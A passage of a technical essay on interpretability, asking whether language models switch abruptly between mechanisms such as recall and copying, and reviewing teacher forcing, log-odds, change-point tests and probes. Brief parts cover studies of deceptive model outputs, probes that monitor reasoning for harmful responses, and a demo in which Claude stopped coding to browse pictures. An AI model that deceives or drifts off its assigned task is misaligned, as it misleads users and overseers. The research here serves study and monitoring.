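The equation builds on an approach that Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) developed in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Their version is closer to a between-run mixture, because they treat a network as being in different computational states depending on the input and explain different inputs with different simple models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead add all three mechanisms together for every input, but a good fit to averages cannot show that adding them is the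 better description.

Averages have hidden this kind of difference before. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* describes an attention head in the open model Pythia-6.9B whose preference between a copied and a recalled answer averaged only 0.03 but had a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts, because the head favoured copying when the answer was a place and recall when it was a language. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports heads that attend to the same things on average but can differ considerably on a given sequence.

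An experiment by Gur-Arieh and colleagues counts against a pure between-run mixture, in which each run uses only one mechanism. They made two mechanisms point to the same item. Suppose two mechanisms point to different items in a list of 20, and each item gets an average probability of 0.35. If each run uses only one mechanism, pointing both at the same item can raise its probability to about 0.70 at most. If their scores add within each run, the probability rises to about 0.96. In the experiment, the model consistently chose the shared item, even though position alone often led to a neighbouring one. This suggests that the mechanisms act together, unless their agreement changes which mechanism a run uses.

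Data on single runs would settle whether the mechanisms blend within a run or vary between runs. The researchers could report the scores of all 20 items for each run before averaging. In a blend, the items indicated by different mechanisms would have raised scores in the same run, while in a between-run mixture only one of them would. Researchers could also test this causally by disabling one pointer at a time in the same run, for example by replacing "Ann" in the donor prompt with a name that the original prompt lacks. If disabling each pointer on its own changed the scores, both mechanisms had influenced that token. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made such replacements and found that the model fell back on position, but they reported totals over many prompts. When only collections of runs are available, researchers can look for a mixture with a statistical check called the fixed-point test.

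The closest evidence across generation steps comes from Islam and colleagues, who measured the shares of prompt and training knowledge in the hidden state. On average, both remained present through most of an explanation, and the balance fluctuated more in longer explanations. But a middling share is weak evidence that both sources influenced the token, because the shares come from the absolute sizes of two projections, and two projections of pure noise would also give a share of about one half on average. The prompt's share also barely differed between answers with invented content (0.46) and answers without it (0.49).

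### Recall against copying

The older experiment by Ortu and colleagues bears more directly on the Eiffel Tower case because it tests competition between recall and copying. The researchers compared the scores of the true and false words in GPT-2 small, then multiplied two heads' attention to the false word by five. The share of prompts in which the true word scored higher rose from 4% to about 50%. Since these heads mainly suppress the copied word, the true word's score must already have been close behind in many prompts.

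That looks like a blend of recall and copying, but some of the apparent recall was probably copying from a different place in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* reports that 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts contain the true answer in the subject's name, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains "Microsoft". With the same two heads boosted by a factor of ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts and in only 23% of the others. When the opening statement also contained the true answer, boosting the heads made that answer less common, which supports the idea that these heads suppress copying in general.

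Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found another fault in the prompts. Without the false statement, GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first in only 5,179 of the 10,000 cases, so in the rest recall may have been too weak to compete with copying. After filtering the prompts, they reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, however, only one head strongly favoured the copied word, and the heads favouring the true word were less specialised. Switching off that head, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the true word, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

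The two mechanisms may be spread over many heads in Llama, which would fit the blend view but leave no small set of components to remove. Alternatively, the method for finding the heads, which converts each component's output directly into token scores, may work poorly on this model. About half of the final scores of both words appeared only in the last layer, which Dotsinski and colleagues could not explain.

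They also changed the task from completing a sentence to answering a direct question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" In GPT-2 small, this raised the share of true answers from 5% to about 50% without any change to the heads. The balance between recall and copying therefore depends heavily on whether the prompt makes the model likely to repeat a sentence.

### Heads that serve both sides

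Some heads may not belong to either mechanism. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, gave a small Gemma model false information about capital cities, either as a single sentence or as a coherent, persuasive paragraph. Removing one particular head raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 after the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after the paragraph. Two of the four heads with the largest effects after the sentence had the opposite effect after the paragraph. *Memory vs. Context?* concludes that intervening on a single head may not reliably push a model towards either source.

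The effects of removing heads were not additive either. After the persuasive paragraph, the probability of the true answer was 0.03. It rose to 0.12 when Li and colleagues removed the head whose removal helped most, and to 0.24 when they removed the top three, but fell back to 0.14 when they removed the top ten, even though removing any one of the ten alone had raised it. The effects probably don't add because later components respond to the output of earlier ones, so each removal changes the effect of the next.

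These results favour shared control, but they also make it harder to measure. If a head contributes to both recall and copying, removing "the copying heads" also damages recall. And if the effect of removing several heads together differs from the sum of their separate effects, a mechanism's calculated share of control may depend on which heads the researcher removes together.

### Correct and faulty mechanisms in the same run

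The clearest sign that mechanisms blend within individual runs comes from a much simpler task. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, asked seven models to finish a line of code with the right number of closing parentheses. One, two, three and four parentheses are each a single token in these models, so the four tokens are all candidates at the same generation step.

The researchers checked which of the four tokens each attention head and MLP neuron favoured. They called a component *sound* if, for at least two of the four answers, it favoured the right token in at least 70% of prompts with that answer, and *faulty* otherwise. Most components raised the scores of right and wrong tokens together. One head in CodeLlama-7B favoured the right token almost every time, but the other components lowered the whole model's accuracy slightly, to 96%.

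GPT-2 XL got every prompt wrong when the answer was three or four parentheses. Rai and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of its ten most reliable heads by at most two, and accuracy rose to about 100%. Multiplying a contribution of zero would have changed nothing, so these heads must already have been active but outweighed in nearly every run. If they had been active in only some runs, as in a between-run mixture, boosting them would have corrected only those runs.

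The evidence has limits. The test prompts for each answer differed only in a three-digit number, so "nearly every run" covers a narrow range of inputs. The researchers boosted the heads at every position in the prompt, which may have changed later computations as well as the final scores. In GPT-2 Medium, boosting five additional heads that work at earlier positions reduced accuracy from about 100% to 4%, which simple addition at the last step would not explain. The labels "sound" and "faulty" describe how often a component is right, so neither group necessarily carries out one identifiable computation.

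### Choosing inputs for the Eiffel Tower test

The example of Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim shows that a test for a suspected switch needs rival mechanisms that predict different tokens. When they predict the same token, a blend, a handover and a single mechanism can all produce the same text. The leaflet that reads "until 1950" meets this requirement at step 28.

Before step 20, the leaflet contains nothing relevant for the model to copy. Finding no influence from copying at those steps would therefore show only that the model cannot copy what the prompt does not contain, not that recall was in control and later gave way. The leaflet would also need to give a different location and completion date for the tower, such as Lyon and 1899. A researcher could then use teacher forcing to keep the output text the same while comparing the model's scores for Paris and Lyon, 1889 and 1899, and 1930 and 1950.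 If both recall and copying affected the scores at all three places, that would favour the view that both mechanisms act at once.

Adding these conflicts could change the balance. Two of the four heads that Li and colleagues compared reversed their effect when the false information became more persuasive, and a model might rely less on a leaflet full of errors. Changing one fact at a time would keep each leaflet close to the original, and comparing those results with the results from a leaflet that changes all three facts would show how much the extra conflicts matter.

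## The view that only the readout or the sampled text changed

Some apparent switches may involve no change of mechanism. An internal quantity may change steadily, with the change looking sudden only after the softmax converts it into a probability. Or sampling may pick one word when another was about as likely, after which the same components respond to different text. Both explanations could apply to the Eiffel Tower sentence.

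### How a steady change can look sudden

When only two words are plausible, the difference between their scores is the *log-odds* of one against the other. Let L be the log-odds of the copied word against the recalled one. The softmax gives the copied word a probability of

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Suppose L rises by 0.5 per token, from −4 to 4, so that the probability of the copied word rises from 2% to 98% over 16 tokens. It goes from 12% to 88% in the middle 8 tokens, and rises by only about 10 percentage points over the first 4 and another 10 over the last 4. If L rose by 2 per token, the middle stretch would last two tokens, and a plot of the probability would look like an abrupt handover. If the software always picks the most probable word, the output changes even more sharply, at the single step where L passes zero.

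The control share can change much less than the probability. Suppose recall raises the recalled word's score by a constant 4, while copying raises the copied word's score by an amount that grows from 0 to 8:

| Tokens since the start | Push from copying | Push from recall | Log-odds | Probability of the copied word | Control share of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 2% | 0 |
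| 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% | 0.33 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 88% | 0.60 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 98% | 0.67 |

Between tokens 4 and 12, the probability rises by 76 percentage points, but the control share rises only from 0.33 to 0.60. Even when the copied word is almost certain, recall accounts for a third of the control. The model blends copying and recall, and the balance between them shifts gradually. Plotting L instead of P would show a straight line.

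An additive rule of this kind can predict sudden changes in a real model, as Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues found in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026). They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a particular outlook, such as narcissism. They then asked a new question and recorded the probability of an answer that fit the same outlook. They also added a vector that favours the outlook to the hidden state, at various strengths. Their equation for the log-odds is

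L = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the added vector. The constant b is the model's initial leaning, a and γ set how much the vector and the examples count, and α makes each further example count for less. Setting L to zero gives the number of examples at which the model becomes more likely than not to adopt the outlook:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With invented values of b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the crossover comes at 8², or 64 examples. A vector that adds 1 to the log-odds lowers it to 6², or 36. In the experiments, the predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.97, even though the equation contains no switch.

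The result doesn't transfer directly to step 20, because N counts examples in separate prompts rather than generation steps within one text. The equation also fits averages better than the raw data, so single runs could still jump at different points. The equation describes behaviour without identifying components, so one mechanism or several could produce the sum.

### When the sampled word makes the difference

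The text so far fully determines the model's scores for the next token, so two runs with the same prompt can only begin to differ when the software samples a token. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, applies this to models that report an earlier choice, and uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating such a report as evidence that the choice already existed.

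Shkolnikov tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with a guessing game. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Shkolnikov's software wrote that reply and the turns that followed, so every run of a given game reached the final question in the same state, and no run could have held a secret choice different from the others'. When asked which option they had chosen, the models spread their answers over the ten options. When the prompt instead stated the secret choice, that option received about 99.9% of the answer probability. In another version, the software sampled a choice and wrote it into the text, and the model later preferred that choice in about 99% of cases.

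The fixed transcripts work as teacher forcing. Shkolnikov saved the model's state at a chosen point, started each question from a fresh copy of it, and scored the possible answers without sampling any of them. This rules out a choice specific to one run, but not a tendency shared by all runs. In the Eiffel Tower case, the model could already strongly favour the leaflet's wording at step 19 in every run.

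Sampling can also produce a word that the model ranks below an alternative. Shkolnikov asked the same two models to count entries in an equipment log. When the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false, including some where the truthful answer had the higher score. A researcher who suspects a switch should therefore check the scores at step 20 before looking for a mechanism. If the leaflet's word had only a 10% probability, the text may have changed direction by chance.

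If the software draws the leaflet's word at step 20, the text now overlaps with the leaflet, which gives the copying heads a phrase to continue. Copying might then become the dominant mechanism from step 21 onward. This would be a real switch, but one caused by the sampled word. Copying and recall might instead keep the same influence as before and continue a different sentence.

Teacher forcing can separate these possibilities. The researcher keeps the first 19 tokens fixed, forces the leaflet's word at step 20 in one run and an equally plausible alternative in another, and then measures copying's influence on the next few tokens. The forced words must differ because two runs of the same prompt with the same text would be identical. If copying's influence rises only after the leaflet's word, that word caused the handover. If it is already high when the model computes the scores for step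 20, the change began earlier.

A theorem in *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) suggests that sudden changes of direction should be common. The paper treats a model's possible outputs as a mixture of different kinds of text, such as stories about cats, stories about dogs and everything else. Suppose a cat story is cut short and the model writes new endings for it. If the cut comes after the story has become recognisable as an animal story but before the first sign of a cat, the new endings will include dogs as well. If it comes later, nearly all of them will be about cats. The researchers call the stretch between these two points a *critical window*.

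To state this exactly, they use a distance that is 0 when two sets of openings are indistinguishable and 1 when they never overlap. Suppose that, at the cut, the openings of cat stories are within ε of the openings of all animal stories, and the openings of animal stories are at least 1 − ε² from those of everything else. The new endings then differ from the full range of animal stories by at most

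ε · (1 + max(1, W) / √2)

where W is the probability of everything else divided by the probability of an animal story. With ε = 0.05 and W = 1, the bound is about 0.085.

The window can be as short as one token. If two kinds of text are equally likely and the next word is 50 times as common in one as in the other, seeing that word raises the probability of the kind where it is more common from 50% to 98%. Li, Karan and Chen apply this idea to a demonstration in which Anthropic's model Claude stopped writing code and began browsing pictures of Yellowstone. They say the coding and browsing transcripts are alike until the model starts to look up Yellowstone, and hardly overlap afterwards.

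Merrill and Srivastava also cut the text and resampled, so the jumps they found in the share of deceptive continuations could have arisen in the same way. But the proof uses no facts about the network's components. It shows that such a jump can occur without a handover, but not whether a handover occurred in this case.

### When a model has settled on an answer

The point at which researchers find that a model commits to an answer depends heavily on how they define commitment. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model answered by completing a five-line template that ended with its verdict. At every token before the verdict, the researchers calculated the log-odds of "yes" against "no" from the model's probabilities for the possible endings. They define the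 commitment point as the first token at which the log-odds favour the eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of 88%) and after which they keep favouring it until the verdict.

By this definition, commitment came an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict across four versions of the task. In the three versions about even sums, that was about 60% of the way through the text. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that doesn't look ahead and stops as soon as the log-odds reach 2 in either direction and the last few readings agree on the direction. On average, this rule stopped within a token of the start, and in the same three versions it picked the eventual answer only 51% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. It would therefore have dated the commitment to a point where the model's leaning barely predicted the verdict.

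The lead also depends on the format of the text. When the researchers repeated the experiment with stricter templates, the average lead in the three versions about even sums fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens, so commitment came about 92% of the way through.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used a stricter definition of commitment and found that the models committed late. Dalton took written solutions to four- and six-digit additions from three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, cut each solution at many points, and asked for the final answer immediately at each cut. A model counted as committed only if its answer was correct at that cut and every later one. Halfway through the reasoning, between 0% and 18.8% of cases met this standard, depending on which version wrote the solution and which one answered. At 80% of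 the way through, the range was 0% to 44.4%.

Both definitions rule out later reversals, so stability alone can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues judge commitment against the model's final answer, right or wrong, while Dalton counts only correct answers. Under Dalton's definition, a model that settled early on a wrong sum would never count as committed. Interrupting a calculation may also prompt the model to give a partial result. Many of Dalton's models could give the right answer before any reasoning, lost that ability after the first few steps, and regained it near the end. A definition based on the first correct answer would have dated those commitments to the beginning.

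A third definition picks out the sentence with the largest rise in confidence. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also cut reasoning traces after each sentence and asked for an answer, but they recorded the probability of the model's preferred answer, whether or not it was correct. The largest rise came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in a Gemma model and after 43% to 68% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where it was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest.

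That ratio is too large for a slow climb over the whole trace. If two answers compete and the log-odds rise steadily, the largest rise in probability can be 4.6 times the next only if the log-odds gain about 3.4 per sentence. That would add up to 136 over 40 sentences, which is implausible, so the log-odds probably stay fairly level and then rise within a few sentences. The change can still be gradual from token to token, because a gain of 3.4 over a 15-token sentence is only about 0.23 per token, less than half the rate in the table above.

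Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. The comparison favours the runs with later changes, because the model still had access to the intact earlier reasoning in those runs, whereas the researchers removed everything after the boundary in the runs with earlier changes. When they changed half of the later numbers, the model kept its answer in 72% of runs, so the text after the boundary also had some influence.

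Like the jumps towards deception, these times are not automatically switch points. Zhang and colleagues tried to change the preference by adding a vector to the hidden state. Their strongest intervention shifted the log-odds by an average of 0.12, while the typical margin was about 2.6. It reversed the preference in 1.6% of states and never changed a final verdict. They did not compare interventions before and after the commitment time.

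### A threshold inside the network

Defenders of abrupt handovers can accept all of this and reply that a smooth change can also become sudden in places other than the softmax. If a quantity inside the network crosses a threshold and later components behave differently as a result, the crossing is itself a causal switch.

Networks do seem to contain such thresholds. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". They recorded the hidden state of the last token after the first layer in each prompt, A and B, then ran the first prompt with that state replaced by

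A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. When the two prompts called for different kinds of continuation, the hidden state after the last layer barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. When the prompts were similar, it changed almost in proportion to α. Untrained networks also responded almost in proportion, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models.

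Janiak and colleagues measured the jump before the model converted its hidden state into scores, so the softmax cannot have caused it. The difference between the scores of the two leading words followed a similar curve, so plotting log-odds would not have straightened the curve. But the experiment varied α artificially within a single generation step, and a model writing ordinary text might never pass through those intermediate states. The experiment also doesn't show which later components respond to the threshold, or whether the threshold is related to recall and copying.

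To show a causal switch in the Eiffel Tower model, a researcher would need a candidate quantity, z, that crosses some level at step 20. Finding that a probe can read z would not be enough, so the researcher would also keep the text fixed, raise z in small equal steps, and record how much the copying heads increase the copied word's score. Increases of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would mean that the heads respond smoothly and only the readout is abrupt. Increases of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 4.6 and 4.8 would mean that the threshold is inside the network.

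Holding z just below that level from step 20 onwards should then keep the copying weak, even with the leaflet's words already in the text. Raising z just above that level at an earlier step should make the copying start sooner, if the leaflet contains something relevant to copy at that step. Changes of the same size in random directions should have neither effect.

In an abrupt handover, copying must also continue to control the output after the switch. With the text fixed, a change made only at step 20 can affect step 28 only through the stored keys and values. If the change alters copying's influence at step 28, the model has carried the effect of the switch forward. Otherwise, z must cross the threshold again at each later step, and the researcher would have to repeat the intervention each time.

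## Whether the readout jumps: change-point detection on probe trajectories

Reading a hidden state takes much less work than intervening on it, so a researcher who suspects a switch at step 20 can begin by plotting a probe's output at each step of the sentence. An apparent jump at step 20 may be only noise or part of a steady climb, so researchers use change-point detection to test for it statistically instead of judging by eye.

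### How the test works

To build a trajectory for the Eiffel Tower sentence, the researcher first trains a probe on other texts, such as sentences the model recalled without a leaflet and sentences it copied from leaflets about invented towers. The researcher then runs the finished sentence through the model and applies the probe at each step, which gives 29 readings between 0 ("recalled") and 1 ("copied").

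Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018), in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*, describe a large family of tests that cut such a series into segments. Each test combines a measure of how badly a segment fits some simple description, a penalty for every cut, and a method of searching through the possible cuts. The best segmentation is the one with the lowest total:

total = misfit / σ² + β · (number of changes)

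For changes in level, the misfit is the sum of squared distances between the readings and the average of their segment. Here σ² is the noise variance and β is the penalty per change. If β is too small, the test mistakes noise for changes, and if it is too large, the test misses real ones. The BIC penalty is ln n per extra parameter for a series of n readings. Each change adds two parameters, its position and a new level, so under BIC β = 2 ln n. A series of 29 readings can be cut into segments in 2²⁸ (about 268 million) ways, but algorithms such as PELT (pruned exact linear time) find the best one without trying them all.

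Take two invented series of eight readings, and suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1:

stepped: 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9

ramp: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8

The stepped series has an average of 0.5 and a misfit of 1.00, which becomes 100 after dividing by σ². Cutting after the fourth reading gives segment averages of 0.15 and 0.85 and lowers the misfit to 0.02, or 2 after dividing. The penalty of 2 ln 8, about 4.2, brings the total to 6.2. The table shows the lowest total for each number of changes. The last row is for a single sloping line, which adds one parameter to the flat description.

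| Description | Stepped series | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 42 |
| One change | 6.2 | 14.2 |
| Two changes | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| Three changes | 13.8 | 14.5 |
| Sloping line | 22.0 | 2.1 |

The test correctly finds one change in the stepped series but wrongly finds two in the ramp, even though the sloping line fits the ramp far better. The same error occurs when a model with discrete states is fitted to a steady climb.

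An older method, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for industrial quality control, uses the *cumulative sum* of the differences between the readings and their overall average ȳ:

S(t) = Σ (y(i) − ȳ), for all readings i up to t

In the stepped series, S runs −0.4, −0.7, −1.1, −1.4, −1.1, −0.7, −0.4, 0. It is furthest from zero after the fourth reading, where the level changes. Sums near the ends of a series vary less by chance than sums in the middle, so the test statistic rescales them:

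C(t) = |S(t)| · √(n / (t(n − t)))

At the fourth reading, C² is 0.98, which equals the reduction in misfit from the cut. The two methods therefore pick the same position when there is a single change in level. The researcher then compares the largest C with the largest value that noise alone would usually produce. This threshold has to be higher than for a step chosen in advance, because noise could produce a large C at any of the 28 positions searched.

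### Where GPT-3.5's answers forked

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) used a Bayesian version of the test on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They tracked the model's final answers, not its hidden states. Like Merrill and Srivastava, they cut the text and resampled continuations, but at every token.

GPT-3.5 first wrote an answer by always picking the most probable token. At each position, the researchers took up to ten candidate tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and had the model write 30 continuations from each one. A second model extracted the final answers. Weighting these by their probabilities gave an *outcome distribution* o(t) for each token, such as 60% for answer A and 40% for answer B. To get a single series, they measured how far each distribution lay from the one at the start:

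y(t) = √( Σ (oₖ(t) − oₖ(0))² ), summed over the possible answers k

A move from 60% and 40% to 5% and 95% gives a distance of 0.78. The measure discards some information. If all the probability is on A at the start, then on B and later on C, the distance is 1.41 for both B and C, so it doesn't show the change from B to C.

Their statistical model gives each segment its own line, with slope βᵢ and intercept δᵢ:

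y(t) = βᵢ · t + δᵢ + noise

An algorithm repeatedly draws plausible values for the number of changes, their positions, the lines and the noise. The share of draws with a change at token t estimates the probability of a change there. The researchers counted an answer as having a change point if one or more changes were over nine times as probable as none, meaning a probability above 90%. They call this ratio a Bayes factor, but it is a Bayes factor only if the model treats the two possibilities as equally likely in advance. Since segments can slope, a straight climb does not count as a change, but an S-shaped climb might because a single line fits it badly.

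They analysed about 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

| Task | Answers with a change point |
|---|---|
| CoinFlip (keeping track of a coin) | 0% |
| StoryCloze (writing a story with one of two endings) | 7% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 27% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice maths) | 30% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 43% |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of four names) | 63% |

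For one HotpotQA question, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. Up to token 34 of its response, the most probable final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. The model then wrote "Mia", and nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara. The researchers call such a token a *forking token*. Some forking tokens were less obvious, such as an opening parenthesis in a maths solution.

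In many of the LastLetter answers that make up the 63%, the distribution stayed uncertain until the model wrote the answer, so the jump only marks where the answer appears in the text. The software also tended to find false change points in nearly flat series because it rescaled tiny fluctuations to look large. To prevent this, the researchers tuned the noise setting by hand and added artificial noise to the series, so the percentages partly depend on those choices.

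Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) found in *Forking Fast* that much of the unevenness in such curves comes from drawing too few samples. An estimated share of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points with 30 continuations and 1.6 points with 1,000. They resampled answers from two open models with 8 billion parameters, using 200 continuations per candidate on 100 exam questions and 1,000 on two questions. The curves became smooth almost everywhere, but a few sharp forks remained. Differences between independent estimates also shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as expected from pure sampling noise.

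To save samples, they used PELT to find the forks and then averaged neighbouring tokens within each segment, giving nearby tokens more weight. Averaging without first finding the forks kept 93% to 96% of the overall gain in accuracy but blurred the forks. In one example, the error rose from 0.009 to 0.272, out of a maximum of 1. Using one flat value per segment instead turned gradual drift into steps.

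The researchers measured these errors against held-out samples, so the comparison is good evidence that some jumps in the outcome distribution are real. It is weaker evidence of how common they are, because the researchers defined a fork as a large difference between neighbouring points, where a smooth curve is bound to fit badly. A real fork, like the jumps towards deception, need not involve a change of mechanism.

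### Trajectories from hidden states

Probes read the model's internal state directly, but their readings can be too unstable to test for a jump. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, trained probes on seven reasoning models to predict harmful responses and wrong maths answers. When a probe read only the latest token, its output changed by an average of 0.26 between consecutive tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. A real switch would be hard to detect among changes of that size.

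The researchers therefore pooled the hidden states up to each token, either by averaging them or keeping the highest value so far in each dimension. They scored the probes by how often they ranked a harmful response above a harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. Probes scored 92.5% on average when they used the highest values, 91.3% when they used averages, and 72.0% when they read a single token.

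Pooling makes it easier to predict how a response will turn out, but harder to tell when a change happened. Suppose the reading for the Eiffel Tower sentence jumps from 0 to 1 at step 20 and stays there. The running average is then 0.05 at step 20 and only 0.34 at step 29, and it would not reach 0.5 until step 38, so an abrupt handover would look gradual. Keeping the highest value instead can make a one-token spike look like a lasting change, because the spike stays in the pooled state until the end.

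Short smoothing windows cause a milder version of the first problem. Averaging over the latest five tokens turns the same jump into a five-token ramp that passes 0.5 at step 22, two tokens late. A researcher who has to pool or smooth should work out what an abrupt switch would look like after the same processing and compare the observed trajectory with that.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether jumps in a readout coincide with visible changes in the text. They trained probes to predict the final answers of two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so the researchers used a probe that takes a weighted average of all the hidden states so far. Another language model marked where the reasoning changed course, such as when the reasoning model reconsidered an earlier step.

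Reconsiderations were less frequent in responses where the probe's prediction stayed stable. In 215 of R1's 522 responses to exam questions, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. Reconsiderations made up 1.5% of the steps (roughly paragraphs) in those responses and 3.3% in the rest.

The timing was much less regular. The researchers defined a probe shift as a change of 0.2 in the probability of the leading answer between two consecutive steps, and checked the next ten steps for a reconsideration. On the exam questions, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as in stretches without one, but on harder science questions it did not. GPT-OSS tended to reconsider before the shift. Different windows and thresholds changed these patterns substantially, so a researcher who chose them after seeing the data could find support for either order.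 A visible change in the wording at step 20 is therefore weak evidence that the readout changes there too.

### A probe trained on the boundary

Wording and position can also confound a probe. Tokens late in a text differ from early ones in many ways, and a probe for "copied" might respond only to phrases common in leaflets. In *ROM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for both problems while studying when a model's reasoning becomes redundant. They placed the boundary at the end of the first correct solution and took the 20 tokens before it and the 20 after it in each of 61 maths solutions. They trained a linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to classify each token as before or after the boundary, and always tested it on solutions it had not been trained on.

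| What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 85.9% |
| Position in the text only | 50.3% |
| Hidden states, with the effect of position removed | 86.4% |
| Words and word pairs only | 63.4% |
| Hidden states, with the effect of wording removed | 84.6% |
| Hidden states, with boundaries swapped between solutions | 48.5% |

When the researchers gave each solution the boundary position of another, accuracy fell to chance, so the probe was not just detecting a difference between any two neighbouring stretches of text. They also applied the original probe after wrong solutions, which end in similar phrases. Its average score was 0.36, compared with 0.80 after correct solutions. Position and wording therefore explain little of the result.

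These controls do not show that the hidden state changes abruptly. Suppose some internal quantity rises steadily through all 40 tokens and passes zero at the boundary. A probe trained with labels of 0 before the boundary and 1 after it tends to learn a steep curve centred on zero, so its output jumps although the quantity does not. Such a probe would also pass the controls for position, wording and swapped boundaries, provided the rise is centred on the true boundary in each solution.

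Another experiment in the same study shows how much the labels matter. The researchers built a more elaborate detector that stops the model once its reasoning looks redundant. When they moved the labelled boundary one solution later and retrained the detector, it learned to stop the model later, and the average output became 36.6% longer.

A probe for the Eiffel Tower sentence should therefore not be trained on labels that put a boundary at step 20. Researchers can avoid this by training it on sentences that are entirely recalled or entirely copied. If only mixed sentences are available, they can leave the ten tokens on each side of the suspected step out of training, then examine the probe's output in that gap. Plotting the probe's linear score, before it is converted to a probability, also removes the sharpening that the nonlinear conversion adds.

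### Drift that looks like a jump

Standard tests assume that the errors in neighbouring readings are independent. This is unlikely in a language model, because neighbouring tokens share almost all of the text before them, and a pooled probe uses nearly the same hidden states twice. A common way to describe such errors is

e(t) = φ · e(t−1) + z(t)

where z is fresh noise and φ sets how much of the last error carries over. With φ = 0.8, a reading that is too high by chance tends to stay high for several tokens, which looks like a new level. The average of 29 such readings is about as reliable as the average of four independent ones.

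*An MDL approach to the climate segmentation problem* (2010) warns that correlation between nearby readings is easy to mistake for changes in level. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) describes one remedy, which is to predict each reading from the earlier ones and look for changes in the prediction errors. Shuffling the readings does not show how large a jump chance can produce, because it destroys the correlation. It is safer to run the whole test on sentences where no switch should occur and count the false alarms.

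The level itself may also wander between real jumps. Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, show the problem with measurements of rock from a borehole, where the signal should jump as the instrument passes from one layer to the next. A standard method found far too many changes. Their own method lets the level μ drift at random, so that a jump δ has to stand out from the drift η:

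μ(t) = μ(t−1) + η(t) + δ(t)

The readings are this level plus the correlated noise described above. The method counts a change only where the estimated level moves by more than √β times the typical size of the drift. If we ignore measurement noise and take the typical drift to be 0.1, this threshold is about 0.2 for the eight-reading series, so the move from 0.2 to 0.8 in the stepped series counts as a change and the moves of 0.1 in the ramp do not.

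The usual tests can miss a smooth trend even when the researcher includes it as an option. Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, analysed the average temperature of central England for each year from 1659 to 2020. When they fitted a model that allowed only changes in level, it found seven, and the last three levels rose in steps because they were following a warming trend. The researchers then simulated 500 series with a trend as weak as the one in the record since 1772, and used BIC to choose between a model with trends and a model with only changes in level. BIC selected the correct model, the one with trends, in only 18% of cases. A lower BIC score for a step therefore doesn't rule out a gradual change.

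### Comparing a step, a ramp and a random walk

A more reliable comparison uses new data. The researcher fits three descriptions of the trajectory and checks how well each predicts runs that played no part in the fitting:

step: y(t) = a before step τ, and b from step τ on

ramp: y(t) = a before step τ, a + (b − a)(t − τ + 1)/w over the next w tokens, and b after that

random walk: y(t) = y(t−1) + η(t)

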